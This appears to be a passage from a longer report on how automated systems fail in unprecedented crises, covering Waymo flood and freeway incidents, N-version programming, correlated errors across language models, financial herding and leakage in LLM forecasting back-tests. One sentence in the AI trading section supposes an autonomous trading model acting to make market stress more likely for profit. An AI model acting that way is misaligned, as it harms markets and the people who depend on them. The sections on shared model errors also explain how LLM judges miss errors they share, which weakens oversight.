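In heavy rain, a robotaxi made the opposite mistake and kept going when it should have stopped. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. According to the recall notice, as described in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), the car had detected the flooded road and slowed down, but carried on. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

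The recall covered 3,791 cars but required only a software change, so the cars did not have to leave the road. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) guesses that the flaw came from overcorrecting earlier versions of the software, which had stopped in traffic at small puddles. Its only evidence is a video, but making cars less likely to stop at puddles can also make them more likely to enter floods.

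Let p be the probability that the water ahead is too deep, F the cost of driving into deep water, and S the cost of stopping in the road for water that was in fact passable. Stopping is the better choice when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × S, or

p > S / (S + F)

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop (an invented figure), the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 2%. But in a storm, a stopped car may block an ambulance. If that makes an unnecessary stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17%. A threshold tuned for ordinary rain can therefore be wrong in an emergency, even if the car judges depth as well as before. When there is room, pulling out of the traffic lane avoids both the deep water and blocking the ambulance.

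Waymo tightened its weather restrictions after San Antonio while it worked on a permanent fix, but these were evidently not enough. A month later, on 20 May, its cars drove into flooded streets in Atlanta. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* describes one that stalled with water near its headlights, and a journalist's ride that entered flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

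Waymo reopened its San Antonio service to riders in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had made its alerts react faster to changing weather and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and steer around it.

The new software was tested by a storm in San Francisco two months later. On 18 November, 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, close to the 66 mm it averages for the whole month. Waymo had cut the number of cars on the road because of the forecast, and shortly after 11 a.m. it paused the service across the Bay Area. Even so, the mayor counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff got her car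 into the right-hand lane.

Reports differ on whether the cars were unable or unwilling to drive through the water, so it isn't clear which mistake they made. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* concluded that the problem might be harder to solve than it looks. But only five cars got stuck, far fewer than in December, and the smaller fleet and early pause probably helped.

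After several days of talks with the city, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports. Koopman had wanted this kind of early suspension in the blackout, and it avoids having to choose whether a car should stop or drive on.

Pausing service requires advance warning, which a substation fire doesn't give. It also takes away transport when people may need it to leave. The loss matters little while most San Franciscans have other ways to travel, but Smith and a colleague have called for emergency plans that allow for "mass dependence" on driverless cars.

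Robotaxis can also get stuck at events known about in advance. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck near the Presidio park in San Francisco after the Independence Day fireworks. Some ran out of battery while idling, and crews had to tow them. Waymo told reporters that severe congestion and unplanned road closures had disrupted its operations (The Next Web, 2026). The city's fire crews handled more than 500 calls that night. Human drivers were trapped too, and one told NBC News he spent two hours in the jam (Gazetteer SF). But a human driver in a jam can switch the engine off, turn round or ask a police officer for the way out.

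### When the car doesn't recognise the problem

A driverless car can hand a situation over to a person only if it detects that situation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, in an order made public six days later. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

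Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that no car hit anything. But the same fault, a failure to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, had already led it to pause freeway rides in May and recall nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway driving resumed in July, so the corrected software had been in use on freeways for about four months when the DMV stepped in. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other cities as well.

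Emergency scenes cause similar trouble, since flares, hoses and parked fire engines look different every time. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, wrote to driverless car companies, saying that some cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones, and obstructing ambulances. On 1 March, a stationary Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, forcing it to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

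Emergency services can draw a geofence, an electronic boundary around a scene, and the company then instructs its cars to keep out. The car only has to receive and follow a message, without recognising a fire itself. Speakers at the supervisors' hearing referred to California's AB 1777, a law on how driverless cars and first responders deal with each other, which includes rules on geofences and communication. But a geofence can fail. A fire department chief testified that during the blackout a Waymo was inside an area that cars had been told to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave the scene to deal with it.

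Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). From 2028, California will fine operators whose cars obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). The fines address an incentive problem, because when a police officer moves a stalled car, the city pays for part of the company's fallback and the company has less reason to improve it.

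Long before the blackout, San Francisco told the state utilities commission in a filing that robotaxis' interference with the fire department was a "continuing threat" to public safety, and asked the commission to hold back their expansion. The commission let Cruise and Waymo expand anyway in August 2023.

Two months later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but the software had not detected that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

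### The crash record and human drivers

Waymo's safety record in ordinary driving puts its emergencies in context. Waymo says that through June 2026, its cars in San Francisco had been in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 6.71, and 0.02 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 0.39. Over the 82.4 million miles its cars had driven in the Bay Area, those rates imply about 500 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, including about 30 fewer with a serious injury or death.

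These are the company's own figures, and they leave out freeways. They also count only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so they exclude harm from, for example, a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. Still, a fair judgement has to include the 30 serious crashes that the cars probably prevented. SFCTA's account of the blackout lists delays to emergency crews but no resulting deaths or injuries. Unless the delays did much more harm than anyone has reported, the cars have so far made San Francisco safer on balance, even counting the blackout.

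That balance could change as fleets grow. The benefit from fewer crashes rises roughly in line with miles driven. The harm in a blackout may rise faster, because doubling the number of stalled cars on the same streets makes them more likely to block one another and the only route to a fire.

It is harder to say how human drivers would have done in the same emergency. Waymo blames the dead traffic lights for most of the gridlock, and the city had to send police to direct traffic and advise people to stay at home. Trains and trams also cut their service. Human drivers don't need permission to cross a dark junction, so a shared queue of requests can't stop thousands of them at once. They can also reverse out of an ambulance's way when a paramedic waves at them, but they may crash more often at dark junctions. Nobody has published crash rates for both Waymo's cars and human drivers at San Francisco's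 dark signals that day, and 7,000 crossings would be too few to compare rates of rare injuries.

A taxi driver can also shake a sleeping passenger awake, a job that a robotaxi leaves to other people. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the city recorded 99 emergency calls because passengers had fallen asleep and remote staff couldn't wake them. If the staff can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, although only about 3% of these calls end in a trip to hospital, an ambulance commander told the Los Angeles Times (*Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, 2026). In a disaster, these calls would compete with real emergencies.

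### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, so the operator gets the hardest ones. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a machine run itself may be out of practice when it fails. Conditions are also likely to be abnormal then, since that is usually why the machine failed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

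Suppose the team in the invented example has an error rate of 15% in crises instead of 10% because it no longer makes most of the ordinary decisions. Total harm then rises from about 1,309 units to 1,709, which is still less than if the system made every decision.

Remote agents get more practice than Bainbridge's operators, because they answer questions from cars every day. But most of those questions are ordinary, and few agents can have worked through a citywide blackout before December 2025. Waymo's fix also takes away some of their practice. If cars cross dark junctions without asking, agents will see fewer of them, and those they do see will be the cases the software couldn't resolve. Reducing the questions was still the right choice, since even a well-trained agent is no use to a car that waits 42 minutes for an answer. But it means agents will need deliberate practice, for instance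 with simulated driving emergencies.

Firefighters and police officers need practice too, because they are often the first people to reach a stalled car. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that this mostly prepared city crews to provide roadside assistance for the company.

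## Separately built systems failing under one shock

People can help only so many cars at once, so engineers often back up one automated system with another. If different teams build the two, they shouldn't make the same mistakes, and the systems should rarely be wrong at the same moment. But a single cause can still make both fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

Systems built separately can still fail in the same crisis. Some cases are so hard that any team is likely to get them wrong. Teams also read the same textbooks and use the same methods, and AI teams often train on the same data, as developers of AI weather models usually do.

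### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the majority's answer wins. The case for the method depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

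Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

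Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 125 of the million cases. This actually happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Every shared fault appeared at both universities. In a questionnaire, the students largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

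Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may also contribute to the overlap, by catching one-off slips but missing subtle misunderstandings that many people share. If that also applies to AI systems, the usual tests make each system more accurate, but its rivals share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

The experiment covered one problem, the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original claim was only that a set of programs may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that extra programs are useless. The question matters again because language models have made extra programs easier to produce, and Shape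 of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with many versions of one specification. Versions written by one language model probably have more in common than versions written by 27 students.

### The joint-failure formula

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA paper, showed why independent teams produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the programs that independent teams might write for a job. For each condition x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail. If someone picks two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail in condition x is θ(x)². Averaging over all conditions, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

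P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of E[θ]², where E[θ] is the average failure rate. Their joint failure rate is instead E[θ]² + Var(θ), where Var(θ) is the variance of the failure rate across conditions and measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. A variance can't be negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and the two rates match only if every condition is equally hard. This is true even if the teams work in complete isolation.

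In an invented example, two systems each fail in 1% of ordinary cases and 50% of crisis cases, and crises make up 1% of all cases. The two systems' failures are independent among ordinary cases and among crisis cases.

| Invented example, per 10,000 cases | Cases | Failures of each system | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 99 | 1 |
| Crisis | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 149 | 26 |

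Each system fails in 1.49% of cases on average. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.0149² = 0.022% of cases, or about 2 in 10,000. The variance in failure rate between normal conditions and crises adds 0.238 percentage points, which brings the total to 0.26%, or 26 in 10,000. Joint failure is therefore about 12 times as common as it would be with independent failures, and 96% of joint failures happen during crises.

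The second system is still worth having, since it cuts the number of cases left without a correct answer from 149 to 26. It gives the correct answer in 99% of the first system's ordinary failures but in only half of its crisis failures. Testing on ordinary days wouldn't reveal this difference, because the two systems fail independently on those days.

The example also understates how often both systems would fail in a crisis, because it treats all crisis cases as equally hard. If both systems failed on half of those cases and neither failed on the other half, each would still fail in half the crisis cases, but there would be about 51 joint failures instead of 26.

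Adding a third system and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. The vote fails when at least two of the three systems do, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³ if each fails with probability θ. When each system fails 1% of the time, the vote fails only 0.03% of the time. When each fails 50% of the time, so does the vote. At 60%, the vote fails about 65% of the time, and adding more voters raises that rate further.

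### Shared mistakes among language models

Companies now use several language models to check one another or vote on an answer, so researchers have measured how often the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a set of 349 models answering harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

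Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to agree, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

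Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong in 82% of cases, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The team's measure takes this general form:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

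The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike.

Models whose mistakes overlap more can still fail together less often if they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. Both are then wrong on 15% of questions. If two better models are each wrong on only 10% but share 80% of their errors, both are wrong on 8%. The second pair is safer overall, although checking one model against the other catches a smaller share of the mistakes.

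The trend has exceptions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions designed to trap them. The five pairs of models with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models with openly available parameters, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. This may be partly because a model that rarely falls for the traps has few failures to share.

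Shared mistakes make polling several models much less useful than it looks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors. Under the correction that applies to patients from one pandemic wave, 30 such estimates are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, independent ones. The lowest correlation on any data set was 0.37, which still makes 30 estimates equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

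*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because a user has to know in advance which model is best. Even so, a lawyer would be wrong to treat agreement among 15 models as strong evidence.

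### Hard questions and unfamiliar ones

Some of this overlap may arise because some questions are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim's and Goel's teams had used, with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of AI models agreed slightly less often than the statistical model predicted.

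Their second experiment gave reason to be cautious about the first. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the correlation also vanished. Without different models for comparison, the analysis attributed every shared mistake to question difficulty. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also proved that some pattern of difficulty can account for any set of shared errors, so test results alone can't show whether models fail together because the questions are hard or because the models are alike.

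Two models may fail together because their training was similar or because the question is hard for every possible model. For someone relying on both, the risk is the same either way. The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula measures how much difficulty varies between questions, and this variation produces joint failures however little the models have in common. Adding a model trained on different data could help in the first case but not in the second.

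Models fail together more often on harder questions almost by definition, but the evidence that they also converge on the same wrong answer is weak. Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity between models on harder questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on others their choices were scattered almost at random. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) gave 423 difficult research questions to five models with internet search, and no model was recorded as answering 244 of them correctly. Of the other 179 questions, 49 were each solved by exactly one model, so a second opinion from the right model would have helped on those.

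None of these tests used unfamiliar inputs. The obscure legal questions were hard, but they resembled other legal questions, and people had already worked out the answers. Zhang and colleagues' tests on weather records come closer, and the AI models in those tests did tend to share errors.

### August 2007 and March 2020

Market panics are the clearest real examples of separately built systems failing together. In a panic, each fund's trades also change the prices the other funds face, an effect that exam questions don't have.

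In August 2007, several large hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily within three days, although the main share indexes showed little sign of trouble on the first two. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that bought recent losers and sold recent winners. It lost money on 7, 8 and 9 August and recovered most of the loss on the 10th. Because funds keep their positions secret, they inferred from prices that one or more large funds had cut their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Cutting these positions would have pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the shares they had bet against, forcing those funds to cut their positions too.

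The funds' forecasts may have been right. Prices largely came back, so a fund that could afford to wait lost much less than one that had to sell at the bottom. The funds' costly mistake was misjudging risk. A model fitted to past prices doesn't show how many other funds hold the same shares, or what happens when they all sell together.

Borrowing forces such selling. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $700 million, and holds $800 million of shares, eight times its capital. If prices fall by 2%, it loses $16 million and has $84 million of its own money left. To get back to eight times its capital, it must cut its holdings from $784 million to $672 million by selling $112 million of shares. If ten such funds hold the same shares, they try to sell $1.12 billion at once, which pushes prices down further and forces more sales. If they hold different shares, the same losses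 lead to much smaller sales of each share.

In March 2020 the shock came from outside the markets. As Covid-19 spread, many kinds of investor sold assets to raise cash. They even sold US government bonds, which usually rise in price when investors are frightened. The sellers included hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to trade these bonds. The Federal Reserve had to buy enormous amounts of government bonds to keep that market working.

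Neither episode is direct evidence about modern AI. The models of 2007 were mostly simpler than today's, and in 2020 human managers, company treasurers and fixed risk rules all pushed in the same direction. Both episodes show that human investors can also sell the same things on the same day, which makes them a poor baseline for judging AI.

### How AI could align trading

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how greater use of AI could worsen forced selling. Firms might rely on a few open-source or purchased models, train on the same data, or arrive at very similar designs on their own. They would then hold similar positions, and a shock could force those with borrowed money to sell together. The Bank adds that AI models may have particular difficulty responding to unprecedented shocks.

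An autonomous trading model might learn that it makes more money during market stress, and act to make stress more likely. Firms may also depend on the same outside supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the cyber security company CrowdStrike disrupted IT systems worldwide and interrupted important banking and payment services. Two banks with completely different models could lose both at once if the models ran on the same service and it failed.

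Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues argue more broadly, including in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2021), that AI does well at routine risk management, where data are plentiful and the rules stay the same, but has few crises to learn from. In a crisis, a bank must decide whether to keep lending and trading or to pull out before others do. If it expects the others to pull out, its best choice is to pull out too. AI systems with similar goals could all reach that conclusion, and much faster than committees of people would.

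That argument depends on how much freedom firms give their AI systems. The systems could also stop a fall by all buying quickly if they judged the shock to be harmless. People in a bank run also choose whether to stay or run, and they often run. The argument about speed is therefore stronger, because central banks have time to intervene in a panic that takes days but may not in one that takes minutes.

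The Bank of England reported that fully autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread. Trading firms and computer-driven hedge funds mostly built their own models, and when they used neural networks, they generally did so within fixed rules and with a person involved. No technique had proved best across the tasks firms tried, which gives them less reason to converge on one. In the Bank's 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. AI agents have become much more capable since then. The section on stress testing covers the tests the Bank ran in 2026.

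AI could also make positions less alike. The Bank notes that better use of data might keep firms from being caught unprepared by price moves, and that investment managers could offer clients more customised portfolios.

AI agents may also be less likely than people to follow a crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic laboratory trading game with language models. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they follow the others against their own hint. The language models mostly relied on their own hints, and did so more than people had in the original experiments, but telling them to maximise profit could make them herd.

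That is good news about copying, but it is not much evidence about correlated positions, because each trader in the game gets a different hint. In a real market, a thousand copies of one model may read the same news in the same second and make the same trade without looking at what the others did.

### What deliberate diversity achieves

Since independent teams tend to make the same mistakes, developers can try to make their systems differ on purpose. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write with different methods, A and B. In its general form, the joint failure rate becomes

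P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to fail in the same conditions and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the invented example has two equally common kinds of crisis. Method A fails in 90% of cases in one kind and 10% in the other, and method B does the opposite. Each still fails in half of all crisis cases, but they fail together in only 9%, and joint failures drop from 26 per 10,000 cases to about 10. If both methods were weak in the same kind of crisis, joint failures would rise to about 42 per 10,000. It is hard to know in advance which methods are weak in which crises when few crises are available to test them on.

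Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to use ordinary model answers, without any crisis data, to find pairs of models likely to fail together. They collected answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke, and ran them through a file compressor. If two models' answers compress well together, the models share patterns of writing, so the compressor gave each pair a similarity score. After adjusting for which characters the answers contained, they compared this score with how often each pair made the same mistake on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

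The most different pairs of models still shared more failures than chance would produce, but their excess was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 0 means chance). The relationship held on all ten tests but was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. It was strongest on two of the hardest tests. Similarity in the meaning of the answers, a simpler measure, showed no such pattern. Tieman and Markou only observed existing pairs and did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

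Adding a different method can help even if it is less accurate than the others, as the Saturday rule was in EDF's lockdown forecasts. The rule helped because demand is a number, so forecasts that are too high can offset ones that are too low. This doesn't work for diagnoses, because two wrong ones can't be averaged into a right one.

For decisions like these, a second system may be more useful for warning of a disagreement than for voting on the answer. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

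An alarm misses the cases in which both systems give the same wrong answer. If the two invented systems did so in 60% of their joint failures, as Kim's models did, about 16 errors per 10,000 cases would go unnoticed, compared with 149 for one system alone. But a person would have to settle every disagreement, and the systems would disagree on about 2 of every 100 ordinary cases and 60 of every 100 in a crisis. A crisis would therefore leave staff with the same kind of backlog that Waymo's agents faced in the blackout.

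## General reasoning models in unprecedented crises

A narrow predictive model, such as a hospital's sepsis score, learns from one kind of record and can fail when a crisis changes the patterns in those records. A general reasoning model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns from a broad mix of text and can take on many tasks. That breadth might help in a crisis with no precedent in the narrow model's data.

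There are good reasons to expect general reasoning models to help in unprecedented crises. Their training text covers past pandemics, bank runs and wars, so an event that is new to one country's records may resemble something the model has learned about. A general model can also use current news without retraining. EDF's methods for repairing its electricity demand forecasts mostly needed a day of lockdown data before they could help, but a language model could lower its forecast as soon as a government announced a lockdown. It may also be able to reason from causes, for instance by inferring that closed offices will use less power. Before the invasion of Ukraine, such a model could have drawn on reports of Russian troops at the border, as human forecasters could.

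General reasoning models may perform poorly in unprecedented crises because their training text stops at a cut-off date. For later events, a model depends on what it can find by searching, and early reports in a crisis are sparse and often wrong. A model that has learned about many crises may also mistake a new one for a familiar kind. Its expressed confidence may not warn users of these errors. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that the confidence language models express is not reliably aligned with their accuracy.

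### Why back-tests flatter language models

Researchers can test this with a back-test, in which they ask a model to forecast a past event as if it had not happened yet. Mueller and Rauh could do this fairly with their conflict model by retraining it every month on earlier data only. Retraining a large language model that way is far too expensive. If its training text includes how a crisis ended, the model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, a problem called look-ahead leakage.

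Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out where leakage distorts scores most. They assume that leaked knowledge pulls the forecast part of the way from what the model would honestly have said towards what happened. If w is the size of that pull, from 0 to 1, the Brier score improves by

b₀ × w(2 − w)

where b₀ is the score the honest forecast would have earned. (Lower Brier scores are better.) Suppose an honest forecast gave a crisis a 5% chance and it happened. The honest score is 0.90. A model that leaked knowledge pulls halfway to the truth forecasts 52.5% and scores 0.23, which removes three quarters of the error. If the honest forecast was already 90%, the same pull improves the score by less than 0.01.

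Leakage therefore inflates scores most on events that surprised people and that the training text covered heavily. That describes most famous crises.

To check the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, which included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the second copy's left them out. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the pull was weaker, so it is better treated as an upper limit there.

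Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some resolved before every model's cut-off and others after all of them. Without any instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. Instructing them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap on average, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the subject closest to war. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than other models, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything from 2023 or later.

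Some of the gap could arise because later questions are harder. Li and colleagues respond that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on questions from late 2024, which its training data probably covered, while GPT-5.1, with an earlier cut-off, scored 0.204 on the same questions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also had fresher background knowledge of that period. Zhang and Stadie prove that back-test scores alone cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. In their check, four of five leading models looked contaminated on questions that had all resolved after the models' cut-offs.

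Search tools can also leak information about later events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with Covid-19. Even if every page were correctly dated, the ranking would give the forecaster a hint that nobody had in 2018.

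Only predictions about events after a model's training cut-off count as forecasts, and a model may know about some events after its stated cut-off. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months or using the model's release date instead. Zhang and Stadie found one probable case of leakage among recent models by comparing GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its cut-off in December 2025. This estimate rests on few questions from before that date and may include side effects of training, but it is almost four times the 0.020 gap between the best language model and top human forecasters a year earlier.

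### Live forecasts against people

ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, avoids most of these problems by asking about events that have not happened yet. It compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

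By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. This half of the benchmark is more relevant to crises, because the other half is generated from data series such as share prices, where a forecaster can do well by looking up past frequencies.

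The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, which is not how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. A new round with human forecasters was planned for autumn 2026.

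Copying market prices is another problem with ForecastBench. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the benchmark's 527 entrants with those prices. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't do reliably better either. A system that repeats the market price will look as good as an expert on this test, but in a crisis it will be wrong whenever the market is.

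Metaculus, the forecasting website, ran contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives the bots' score relative to the humans, with a negative score meaning the humans won.

| Quarter | Bots' score against people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
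| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

These results are already old for this field. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is a less rigorous test than the quarterly contests. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

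It is now hard to argue that people are clearly better than AI at ordinary forecasting questions, but most of the questions tested are ordinary. Good Judgment quotes two of ForecastBench's market questions: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, reports that the questions resolved by then leaned towards the shortest time horizons. Poor forecasts on a handful of crisis questions would barely change a system's average score.

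### Scoring the surprises

ForecastBench reports data questions and market questions separately, but it does not separate expected outcomes from surprising ones. Splitting the results that way after the event would recreate the forecaster's dilemma seen in the weather studies, because forecasters who exaggerate every risk would look best on the surprises. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the crisis-like questions in advance, using only what people knew at the time.

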